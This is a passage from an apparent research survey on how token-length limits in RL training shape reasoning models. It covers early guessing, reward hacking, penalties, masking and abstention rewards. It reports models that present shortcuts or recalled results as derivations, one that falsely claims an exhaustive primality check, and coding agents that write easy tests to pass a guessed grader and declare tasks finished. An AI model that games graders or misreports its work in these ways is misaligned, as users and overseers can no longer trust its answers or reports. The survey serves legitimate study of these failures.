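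It is tempting to conclude that these models guess first and make up the reasoning afterwards. But an early settled answer can have other causes:

- The model may know the answer, or be able to work it out without writing anything down.
- The work before the settling point may be a full derivation, as the altered numbers suggest for gpt-oss-20b.
- The later text may be a check that found no error. In the question about Allen's age, the last 500 tokens left 109 unchanged, but earlier reasoning had corrected 112 and 119, and a later check could have done the same.

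Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless, since it may calibrate the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions. A forced answer shows only what answer the model would have given at that moment.

If a model settles on its answer early but would still write 760 more tokens, a length limit that teaches it to skip them does little harm. Datta and colleagues estimate that stopping rules could save about 500 tokens per query with a 2% drop in accuracy. In an early guess, by contrast, the model stops before its answer has settled.

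### Reading the reasoning for a missing step

A reader can also look for the point where the answer appears without support. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts (2026)*, two AI models independently judged 239 correct attempts without knowing which training method had produced them. They separated minor flaws from flaws that the answer depended on, and agreed on 228 attempts. Judges who agree could both be wrong, so it is valuable to check their judgments against those of human experts.

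*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check to science and mathematics problems. It uses the term *solution hacking* for a correct answer that a model reaches by a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. The shortcut may be a guess, a numerical search, a formula recalled without derivation or a pattern extended from a few cases. The same technique can be legitimate elsewhere. For example, trying every candidate is valid if the model shows that it has covered them all.

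PhD-level experts labelled 300 solutions without seeing any AI judge's verdict, and found shortcuts in 35.2%. Three AI models then judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. GPT-4.1 used shortcuts most often, in 44.1% of its correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview least often, in 8.2%. Across all answers, shortcuts were more common on harder problems, at 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

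The panel found only 61% of the shortcuts the experts had identified and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An earlier AI judge accepted the claim, but an expert calculated that the number was 23² × 1867. Because the panel misses more shortcuts than it wrongly reports, Ren and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds. These percentages are better evidence about groups of solutions than about any single one.

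Checking each step for errors isn't enough either, because a guess may contain no false statements and simply leave out the derivation. An ordinary step checker missed 14.7% of the shortcut solutions and flagged 53.0% of the honest ones, often for small mistakes.

One example in Ren and colleagues' audit comes very close to an early guess. Asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, a model got stuck on the tension analysis, wrote "Given time constraints, let's recall known fact", and gave the right shape with a two-line justification. Tang and colleagues' model also mentioned time just before it guessed. But the audit covers much more than early guesses, including numerical searches, which can take many tokens. Ren and colleagues also did not compare models trained under different length limits.

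They also tested whether the models could derive the answers without shortcuts, using four prompts that banned shortcuts in different ways and let the model reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously. Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from answers without a proper derivation.

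Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning is the cause, because giving up never earns a reward. They do not claim to have shown this, and they propose a controlled training experiment to test it. Their argument, like the comparison with an exam, does not depend on a length limit.

### Is an early guess reward hacking?

If someone needs an answer within 8,000 tokens and the model can't finish a derivation in that space, its best guess is more useful than no answer. Developers sometimes deliberately train models to answer when they reach a length limit, even if they have to guess. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs (2025)* describes a recipe that interrupts the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, tells it that time is up and has it give a final answer.

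A narrow definition of reward hacking also leaves out most early guesses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies cases in which a flawed verifier accepts incorrect answers, so reward rises while correctness falls. Under the common reward scheme, a guess earns reward only if it is correct, so when guessing raises reward, the model also gets more answers right within the limit.

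The argument for the label is that developers use the final answer as a proxy for what they want. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a gap between the reward used in training and the true reward, which they say also depends on whether the reasoning is complete and sound. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning (2026)* measured this gap on mathematics and coding problems. When correct answers were rewarded, lucky guesses scored about as well as sound solutions, and nearly correct reasoning with a wrong answer scored about as badly as complete failures. Qian and colleagues argue that training should penalise a correct answer that the reasoning doesn't support, because rewarding it encourages "premature guessing".

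Whether the collapse to nine tokens is a failure depends on the model's purpose. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* calls it a "clear case" of reward hacking because the model bypassed the reasoning entirely, but the same passage describes the model as learning to predict the right label better. The short answers were enough if the developers wanted only good predictions, but the model avoided the task if they wanted it to be able to explain and check its predictions.

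Two further facts should decide most cases. One is whether the response labels a guess as a guess. The response about triangles in a grid gave a wrong answer but called it "an educated guess", so a reader would know not to rely on it. The rope solution presented a remembered result as a derivation, which misleads readers about how well supported the answer is, even when it is correct.

The other is whether the length limit still applies. In the earlier example, a guess was right 25% of the time, while continuing with enough room would have been right 55% of the time. A model that keeps guessing under the larger budget therefore gives up more than half of the correct answers it could have reached. Its reward rose in training while its correctness in use fell, which is the same failure that makes reward hacking a problem. The verifier made no mistake, though, so this still falls outside the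 mechanism that Moya and colleagues study.

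## What happens when a model trained under a limit is given more room?

People often give a trained model far more tokens than its length limit allowed in training. In tests so far, models trained under tight limits keep writing at roughly the length they learned, and on hard mathematics they do much worse than the versions they started from.

### Why more room may not help

Wu and colleagues explain why a model may not benefit from a larger token budget at test time. Since unfinished attempts earn no reward in training, the model learns to finish within the training limit and keeps doing so when it has more room. If it does continue past the limit, for example to token 20,000 after training under a limit of 16,000, it is working at a length that training never covered, and Wu and colleagues note that reasoning at such lengths is often repetitive and wordy.

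This argument gives a reason to expect shorter responses, but not necessarily guessing, since a response that ends at token 15,000 may contain a full solution. A model might also do well in unfamiliar conditions if it has learned a general procedure, such as checking its result and trying again when the check fails, because it could in principle repeat that procedure at any length. Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems reliably teaches such procedures.

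### Ahead at the limit, behind with more room

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested this directly. They trained three small models with GRPO under limits of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, which cut off most of the original models' attempts at AIME problems. They then tested the models with much larger budgets. In one run, they trained Qwen3.5-4B under a limit of 8,000 tokens and got these accuracies on AIME 2024 and 2025:

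| Test budget (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| After training | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

With 8,000 tokens, the trained model is more than five times as accurate as the original, which rarely finishes within that limit. Above 16,000 tokens, the trained model's accuracy stops changing, while the original keeps improving and overtakes it. Someone who tested both models only at the training limit would pick the less accurate one for any use that allows 32,000 tokens.

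Zavidnyi and colleagues call this effect *budget internalization*. All 18 of their main runs (three models, two limits each, three random seeds) show the same reversal. Qwen3.5-4B trained under a 4,000-token limit scored 34.8 points above the original model when given 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points below it when given 64,000. With 64,000 tokens available, the trained model wrote 4,970 on average, compared with 27,320 for the original. Because that average is above the training limit, the model had learned to work more briefly whatever the budget, rather than to stop at token 4,000.

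Most of the gain at the training limit did not come from guessing. When Zavidnyi and colleagues cut off the original model's reasoning at 4,000 tokens and forced an answer, its AIME score rose by 8.9 points, about a quarter of what training added at the same budget. The trained model must therefore have made more progress within the same limit. On the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, forcing an answer added 56.2 points, so a model that only learned to answer in time could gain far more there.

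The loss at large budgets is harder to classify, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model guessed early or followed a short derivation that failed. The researchers removed the trained model's final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens, but its accuracy on AIME with a budget of 64,000 tokens did not change. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself, not merely taught the model to stop early. That is plausible, but 2,600 tokens is few compared with the 27,320 that the original model used, and Carlon and colleagues found that models often stay with a wrong answer when they continue.

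Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of rewarding early answers. They trained the original model by imitation, separately, on two sets of its own correct responses. One set contained responses that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens. For the other, they cut the reasoning in longer responses at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and kept the response only if the answer was right. Accuracy at 64,000 tokens rose from 78.8% to 83.0% with the natural endings and fell to 40.4% with the forced ones. Some of the forced answers may have been well supported, because a model can settle on its answer long before it stops writing. Still, the result shows that training on early answers that happen to be right can nearly halve a model's accuracy, even without reinforcement learning.

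On other tasks, scores fell much less when responses got shorter. The version of Qwen3.5-4B trained under an 8,000-token limit cut its average response on GPQA Diamond from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 and lost 2.2 points at the largest budget. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it went from 38,320 tokens to 8,310 and lost 1.0 point. The models in these experiments have only four to five billion active parameters. Zavidnyi and colleagues also say they can't tell whether a model represents the limit internally or has just become briefer.

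A limit that seems long enough for the training problems can also be too short for unfamiliar ones. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics under different limits and then all tested with a budget of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on problems like those in training stopped improving once the training limit reached 256 tokens, but accuracy on unfamiliar problems kept rising with the limit. Because every model had the same test budget, the difference came from training.

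### How far gains can reach past the limit

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reasoning models on AIME 2025. They collected 16 responses per problem with a budget of about 32,000 tokens, then cut each response to smaller budgets and rescored it. Accuracy generally levelled off at around 16,000 tokens, and doubling the budget to 32,000 added almost nothing.

This plateau is weak evidence about length limits in reinforcement learning. Some of the ten models had learned only by imitation, and the ones trained by reinforcement learning did not use the extra room clearly better or worse than a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. The remaining problems may also have been too hard for these models at any length.

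Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy mathematics problems under limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained at 4,000 did best of the three when tested at 4,000, but raising its test budget from 8,000 to 32,000 did not improve its results, and it tended to stop early with wrong answers. With a test budget of 16,000, the model trained at 16,000 did worse than the one trained at 8,000, which Setlur and colleagues attribute to the noisier updates that long attempts produce.

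Their explanation uses a simple model of reasoning. Suppose a model tries one candidate solution after another, each wrong with probability $p$, and can always recognise a correct one. After $k$ independent tries, its chance of success is

$$1 - p^k$$

If each independent try fails with probability $p = 0.9$, one try succeeds 10% of the time, ten tries 65% and twenty tries 88%. Training can improve the result by lowering $p$, which makes the first tries better, or by raising $k$, the number of tries. A short limit leaves no room for a larger $k$, so training can only improve the first tries. The model then gains little from extra tokens, because it never learned to keep trying.

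Wrong answers normally raise $k$. When an attempt ends on its own with a wrong answer, the update makes the end-of-sequence token less likely at that point, and some of the probability moves to continuations such as another check. A truncated attempt contains no end-of-sequence token, so the update instead makes the additional checks less likely, which discourages persistence.

The argument depends on the model being better at checking answers than at finding them. Setlur and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, checking is easy, and models trained under limits of 512 to about 1,000 tokens kept improving at budgets 8 to 16 times as large. In multiplication of long numbers, checking is about as hard as calculating, and 16 times the budget added at most 2 points. After they taught the model to verify its intermediate steps, it made much better use of extra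 room.

Their recipe, also called e3, raises the length limit and the difficulty of the problems together. For each stage, it uses the smallest limit $B$ for which doubling the budget would raise the current model's accuracy by no more than a fifth:

$$J(2B) \le 1.2 \times J(B)$$

Here $J(B)$ is accuracy at a budget of $B$ tokens, and $B$ must be at least a reasonable minimum, such as the model's average response length. If a model scored 30% with 4,000 tokens, 40% with 8,000 and 46% with 16,000, the rule would reject 4,000 and accept 8,000. The rule matters most for hard problems. Training on a mixture that included hard problems with an 8,000-token limit produced overly short solutions. The model trained only on easy problems did better on AIME 2025 when given 32,000 tokens.

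The final model trained on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with a limit of 16,000. It scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, up from 35.5% for the original Qwen3-1.7B, and 24.7% on the HMMT 2025 competition, up from 22.2%. Its accuracy kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice the final training limit. Setlur and colleagues say that repetition in very long responses kept them from going further, and that they have not tested larger models or other kinds of reasoning.

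### Reasoning Cache

Wu and colleagues avoid very long responses by splitting the reasoning into rounds, none of which exceeds a length that the model already handles. Reasoning Cache works as follows:

1. The model reasons about the problem for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It summarises this work, together with any earlier summary, in one or two paragraphs.
3. The software discards the full reasoning and keeps the summary.
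4. The model starts a new round from the problem and the summary, and it can check the earlier result, refine it or try another method.

The model's final answer is the one it gives in the last of a set number of rounds. Twelve rounds give it 192,000 tokens of reasoning, but it never works with more than one round's reasoning and a short summary at a time, which also reduces the compute needed for generation.

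The method helps even without training. Wu and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-4B to reason from summaries. They rewarded each round for the correctness of its own answer, and they stored old summaries so that the model could practise late rounds without generating all the earlier ones. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary GRPO under a limit of 32,000 tokens, the longest they could manage reliably. The results on three sets of competition and science problems were:

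| Set-up | HMMT 2025 | AIME 2025 | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one response | 39.8% | 46.0% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO, one response | 48.3% | 54.8% | 21.5% |
| Original model with Reasoning Cache | 56.7% | 59.4% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO with Reasoning Cache | 60.2% | 66.0% | 33.5% |
| Reasoning Cache training and use | 66.3% | 74.9% | 34.1% |

The Reasoning Cache rows use 192,000 tokens, or 256,000 for FrontierScience. Wu and colleagues report that the trained model reached nearly 70% on HMMT with 512,000 tokens. Of the 26.5 points gained on HMMT at 192,000 tokens, about 17 came from the rounds alone and the rest from training. Raising the ordinary length limit to 32,000 tokens gave a modest gain in mathematics and none in science.

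These results fit the claim that models trained under a limit have abilities that don't appear in a single response, but they don't show that the original model was guessing. With Reasoning Cache, the model also still stops early, ending each round within about 16,000 tokens before the software restarts it. On AIME 2025, a specialised reasoning model of the same size still did better with one long response, scoring 81.3%.

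Wu and colleagues list several limitations. Rewarding each round separately doesn't encourage the model to explore ideas that would help only in later rounds. Training the model to write better summaries made the results worse, probably because a good summary gets no reward when the next round fails for other reasons. Specialised reasoning models gain less because they sometimes ignore the summary or leave out key details. The method also suits problems that can be captured in a few paragraphs, and should work less well for long searches where the model must remember every option it has tried.

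### What a penalty on length does to other behaviour

Developers can also shorten reasoning by making long correct answers worth less. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 mathematics problems with the reward

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z))$$

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $z$ measures how long the attempt is compared with other correct attempts at the same problem, and $\sigma$ converts this to a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a right answer earns between 0.6 and 1, however long it is.

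This penalty creates a much weaker incentive to guess than a hard limit does. In the earlier example, a guess has a 25% chance of being right, and continued work with enough room has a 55% chance. Under the penalty, continued work has an expected reward of at least $0.55 \times 0.6 = 0.33$, while the guess has at most 0.25. The side effects of a penalty are therefore only a rough guide to those of a limit.

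The trained model took more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained one, the original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had judged the text paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word. With 100 tries per model, the gap could partly be chance. The trained model went back to checking every word when asked to work step by step, so it had not lost the ability.

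On two code-editing tasks, a more heavily penalised version of the model often left out parts of the file that needed no changes, and its reasoning did not mention the omission. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part did need a change, the model included that part again. Shortening harmed the result in these cases, but none of them was an early guess.

The penalty also made the model's reasoning more faithful, meaning that it more often showed what the answer relied on. The researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The shorter its reasoning had become in training, the more often that reasoning showed that the model had used the hint. This contradicts earlier work, which searched for keywords instead of checking whether the reasoning used the hint. The result depends on where the hint appears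 in the question. Overall, the researchers found no critical harm, though they tested only small models.

### Agents that wrap up early

Coding agents, models that work through long tasks by running commands and editing files, sometimes stop before finishing. None of the companies and researchers who describe this behaviour attributes it to a length limit in training.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can track how much of its context window remains and may start to wrap up its work as it nears the end. An Anthropic engineering post describes this "context anxiety" in agents that built whole applications. Summarising the earlier conversation was not enough to prevent it, so the engineers cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written notes. The next model, Opus 4.5, largely did not behave this way, and they dropped these resets.

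The term comes from *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Its engineers saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts and leave tasks unfinished with plenty of room left, because it consistently underestimated its remaining tokens. They fixed this by enabling a context window of one million tokens but using at most 200,000, which suggests that the model was responding to its estimate of the remaining space. Cognition suspects that training taught the model to track its token use, which is different from learning from truncated attempts.

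To reduce the giving up they saw in their Tower of Hanoi tests, Igbinedion and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to imitate correct solutions that contained no claims of lacking room. On the hardest puzzles, which had seven disks, the rate of detected context anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle in 30 to two.

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) tested agents that decide for themselves when to condense their context. When told to wait until the budget was 85% full, the model Kimi first condensed its context at a median of about 84%. Without that instruction, it did so at 29%. The paper's explanation is that many models are trained to keep their context short. However, condensing context early is different from guessing or giving up, and a preference for short contexts could come from many parts of training.

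Fu's July 2026 essay *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that work out which tests an evaluator will probably run, write a few easy ones, pass them and declare the task finished. Fu attributes this to models learning to satisfy a grader whose standards they have guessed. The stopping rule covers this case too, because a shallow grader raises the chance $g$ that unfinished work will pass. More tokens would not remove the incentive to stop early. Fu reports that forcing the agent to continue with a crude loop, or giving it better examples to imitate, helps a great deal.

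## Which changes to the reward or the update reduce early guessing?

Whether guessing increases the expected reward depends on the model's chances of answering correctly and on the scores for wrong answers and truncated attempts. Developers can change those scores or how the update uses them. Most experiments on such changes report length, truncation and accuracy, but hardly any count guesses, so the effect on guessing mostly has to be inferred from the incentives.

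### Penalties for reaching the limit

The simplest penalty gives a fixed low score to every attempt that reaches the length limit without an end-of-sequence token. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong et al., 2025) includes such a score in its reward. A fixed penalty makes overruns rarer, but if it is below the score for a wrong answer, it also encourages bad guesses.

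In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and several universities replaced the sudden drop with a slope. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. For an attempt $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, they then add

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

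$L_{\max}$ is the length limit, 20,480 tokens in their runs, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the length of the penalty zone just before it, 4,096 tokens. The penalty is zero up to token 16,384 and rises to one point at the limit. A truncated attempt therefore scores about −2, while a wrong answer before the penalty zone scores −1.

In the earlier example, a guess is right 25% of the time and continued work finishes correctly 10% of the time. A guess before token 16,384 earns −0.5 on average, and continuing earns at most −1.7. Without the length penalty, continuing would earn −0.8, so the penalty increases the advantage of guessing from 0.3 points to at least 1.2. Even a guess that is certain to be wrong earns more on average than continuing whenever the chance of finishing correctly is below one third.

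Inside the penalty zone, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.24 points, and a right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one. Further reasoning therefore raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of being right by more than about 12 percentage points per 1,000 tokens.

Adding the penalty still raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%. But guesses are almost never right on AIME, and the team had rewritten its training problems to have whole-number answers, many of which are presumably hard to guess. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how the penalty would work on tasks with guessable answers.

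The recipe also drops every group in which none or all of the attempts are right. Without this filter, in a group with one wrong answer and seven truncated attempts, the wrong answer would score −1 and the others −2, and the update would reinforce the wrong answer as strongly as if it had been right. The filter still keeps a group in which one attempt guesses correctly and the rest fail.

The size of the penalty can be changed in the code in nano-verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for training software. Doubling it would lower the reward for a truncated attempt to −3 and make guessing even more attractive.

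Some developers instead give credit for work that an attempt completed before reaching its limit. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent that receives half a point if it solves the task but reaches its limit on tokens, turns or time. Tests can check the agent's code whether or not it has declared itself finished, so it has less reason to stop early.

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang and colleagues get a similar effect in mathematics by putting several problems into one attempt. With three problems, each right answer completed before the cut-off earns a third of a point, so attempts can have different rewards even if the limit truncates all of them. The method still fails if the limit is too short for the first answer, or if every attempt completes the same number of right answers. It probably also gives the model a new reason to guess, since it can use tokens saved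 on the first problem for the other two.

### Length penalties that apply only to right answers

A penalty on every long attempt, correct or not, can by itself reward guessing, because a short wrong answer then scores higher than a long wrong one. If a correct answer earns one point and brevity earns up to one more, an instant wrong answer scores about as much as a long correct one. *HMPO* (2026) warns that such penalties produce overly short, incorrect responses.

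Multiplying the reward by a length factor avoids rewarding short wrong answers, because they still score zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that adding a length term lowered the task reward at every strength tested, while multiplying by a length factor let the task reward keep rising.

*HMPO* also multiplies, but it gives a correct answer beyond its adaptive budget a score of zero. This restores the incentive of a hard limit, because a correct answer that comes too late earns no more than a wrong one.

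Length penalties can also have less effect than the training curves suggest. *The Halt Vector* (2026) gave each problem its own token budget and never scored a long correct answer below a wrong one. The budgets shrank by 30–60% during training, but the finished model reasoned for as long as the comparison model. The savings came from the 6.6% of responses in which the model settled on an answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. These responses ran for 2,289 tokens after the model settled, instead of 6,369. The paper's explanation is that a single score for a 5,000-token response gives the model little information about where it should have stopped.

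### Leaving truncated attempts out of the update

Masking leaves truncated attempts out of the update. The argument for it is that a truncated attempt may contain sound reasoning that only needed more tokens, and a low score gives the model no information about that reasoning. In the early runs of *DAPO*, masking stabilised training and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%.

He et al. compared two kinds of masking with ordinary training, using the same 7-billion-parameter model, a limit of 8,000 tokens and groups of 16 attempts. One version computes advantages from the whole group, then sets those of truncated attempts to zero. The other removes truncated attempts first, then computes advantages from the finished ones.

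The difference is easy to see in the earlier group of eight, which had one lucky guess, two wrong answers and five truncated attempts:

| Method | Lucky guess | Each wrong answer | Each truncated attempt | Average of the three that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +0.63 |
| Masking after computing advantages | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.63 |
| Masking before computing advantages | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

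Masking truncated attempts after computing the baseline stops the update from discouraging them, but it still rewards stopping on average. Masking them before computing the baseline removes that reward too, so guessing is reinforced only if guesses are right more often than the other finished answers to the same problem. However, on a hard problem, a model that will probably be wrong does better by never finishing, because reaching the limit carries no penalty.

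The results fit these incentives. With masking beforehand, accuracy on finished answers kept rising, but the truncation rate climbed steadily and overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues call this "a form of reward hacking". Masking afterwards gave results between those of masking beforehand and ordinary training.

Finished-answer accuracy could have risen because the model guessed less or because it stopped finishing hard problems. The team did not inspect the answers to distinguish these explanations.

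He and colleagues suggest that masking beforehand may have failed to raise accuracy at 32,000 tokens because it left fewer attempts to learn from as truncation rose. They chose not to mask, because training without masking gave the same accuracy with shorter responses and did not prevent later gains under a higher limit.

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze opposes masking in general. No filter hides a model's overlong responses when it is in use, so training on the filtered set prepares it for conditions it won't meet. Harder problems also tend to need longer reasoning, so masking disproportionately removes attempts at them. Masking after the rewards are averaged has another flaw, because the masked attempts still count in the average that the others are compared with.

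kalomaze's cautionary example is Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, in which rewards rose while test results got worse. The team reported that larger batches solved the problem. kalomaze reads the team's graphs less optimistically but concedes that too many other factors changed to blame the mask for the worse results.

The ablation by He and colleagues supports the central objection, because truncation did increase when nothing discouraged it. But one alternative kalomaze recommends is to keep truncated attempts and score them as failures, the common scheme that rewards early guesses. The choice is between a model that overruns the limit on hard problems, which is easy to count, and one that may guess on them.

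A related result comes from distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) tested a method that trains only on the first 100 tokens of each attempt. By step 250, responses averaged about 20,000 tokens and 57% were truncated, compared with about 10,000 tokens and 20% when training used complete attempts. The paper attributes the difference to the model getting little practice at stopping when training leaves out the endings.

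*DUET* (2026) keeps an attempt once a program detects a complete answer in it. It abandons most of the others but lets a random few continue to their natural end and counts those more heavily in the update, because dropping them all would bias training towards problems that the model already solves. If one in ten continued, each would count about ten times. Hard problems then keep roughly their proper weight, but the updates are noisier.

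### Estimating what unfinished work is worth

Unlike GRPO, PPO has a second network, the value network, that can estimate how an unfinished attempt would have ended. PPO can therefore use a correction like the one Pardo and colleagues proposed for simulated robots.

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), also from ByteDance, applies the idea to reasoning models:

1. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens per attempt in each training step.
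2. Finished attempts make way for new problems, while unfinished ones pause and continue in the next step, up to 24,000 tokens in all.
3. The model trains on the new tokens of every attempt, finished or not, although the method can leave out the latest ones because their estimates are noisy.
4. The value network trains only on finished attempts, whose outcomes are known.

Let $V(s_t)$ be the value network's estimate at token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward, which is zero until the attempt ends. The advantage of a token is a sum of later changes in the estimate:

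$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The team set $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so changes more than about 20 tokens ahead have little weight. (This $\lambda$ is a weighting factor, unrelated to the penalty for wrong answers.) At a pause, the method assumes that the next token would leave the estimate unchanged. This makes the last $\delta$ zero, so the method neither rewards nor penalizes reaching the 8,000-token window.

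This also removes the incentive to guess before the window. In the earlier example, continuing with enough room succeeds 55% of the time, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If the value network estimates this correctly, stopping to guess has an average advantage of −0.30.

The method reached 62% on AIME 2024 from a 32-billion-parameter base model, compared with 60% for a strong PPO variant and 50% for *DAPO*. It took 60% less time to match ordinary PPO with attempts of up to 20,000 tokens. Response length rose, dipped and then settled above that of ordinary PPO, so the window did not shorten the model's reasoning. The paper doesn't test for guesses, and the overall limit of 24,000 tokens still creates an incentive to stop early and guess, though at a greater length.

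The value network's estimate can also be wrong. If it assigns too high a value to a certain style of reasoning, the update will reinforce that style whether or not it leads to correct answers.

Other methods stop attempts early when estimates suggest they will fail. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that every such method must define how an unfinished attempt counts. It describes early stopping as better suited to mathematics, where an early wrong step often ruins the rest of the attempt, than to agent tasks, where the last action may decide the outcome.

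*ESPO* (2026) lets the model finish anyway and counts the correct attempts that such cuts would have stopped. A developer could use the same check on any length limit.

### Better optimisation under a hard limit

*DLER*, from NVIDIA, keeps the plain rule that an attempt over the limit scores zero. It argues that the accuracy losses in earlier work came from how the algorithm handles this rule, and it identifies three problems with that handling.

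The first change is to the standard GRPO formula, which divides by the spread of rewards within each group. In a 7-billion-parameter model before training, the team found that the variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 under a 16,000-token limit to 0.40 under a 4,000-token limit. They replaced the group's spread with the spread across the whole batch. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with standard GRPO, but with the change it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher at the same length.

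Batch-wide scaling also weakens the reinforcement of lucky guesses, although the team didn't adopt it for that reason. In a group of eight, GRPO reinforces a lone correct attempt 2.65 times as strongly as a correct attempt in a group where half succeed. With batch-wide scaling, the ratio falls to 0.875/0.5, or 1.75. Batch-wide scaling also keeps the effect of a small bonus for a boxed answer small.

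The next problem is a loss of variety. To keep training stable, GRPO restricts how much an update can raise a token's probability. Under the usual setting, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. About 1% of tokens hit this ceiling, and many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. The team raised the ceiling so that the model could keep learning to use these words.

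Finally, many groups of 16 attempts gave no useful signal because every attempt got the same score. At the start, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half the problems, mostly because of truncation. Later, all 16 were right on about 40% of problems. The team discarded both kinds of group and drew new problems, as in *DAPO*. This change let responses grow back towards the limit instead of levelling off at half of it.

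The team trained two DeepSeek models under a limit of 4,000 tokens and a stronger Nemotron model under 6,000, then tested them with 32,000:

| Model | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy on MATH | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 10,499 → 2,466 | 84.3% → 87.0% | 29.8% → 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 7,747 → 2,405 | 93.6% → 94.2% | 55.4% → 55.6% |
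| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, 8 billion parameters | 5,996 → 2,735 | 95.4% → 95.0% | 66.4% → 63.5% |

In these results, the two DeepSeek models gave shorter responses with little or no loss of accuracy. As in *ThinkPrune*, accuracy gains from further training may hide losses caused by the limit. The stronger Nemotron model lost almost three points on AIME. The team recovered them by taking only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaling them to 70%, and adding them to the original model. Responses were still 46% shorter.

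It is still unclear whether the models guess on problems they can't solve. On AIME, training shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong responses from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its right ones from 245 to 108. Before training, the model took three times as many steps on problems it got wrong as on those it got right, and afterward it took almost the same number on both. It may have dropped futile loops, as the team believes, or it may now give up sooner and guess. Rerunning the last part of the wrong responses would help show which.

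### Letting the model say "I don't know"

An abstention reward gives the model an alternative to guessing or exceeding the length limit. The usual scheme, similar to that of Mohamadi and colleagues, penalizes a wrong answer by $\lambda$ and gives zero reward for "I don't know". Researchers have mostly tested this on short factual questions, where length limits hardly matter, so the experiments are better evidence about excessive abstention than about early guessing.

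Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Training reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, only a prompt that allows abstaining | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for right, 0 for everything else | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| 1 for right, 0 for "I don't know", −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
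| Their own method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

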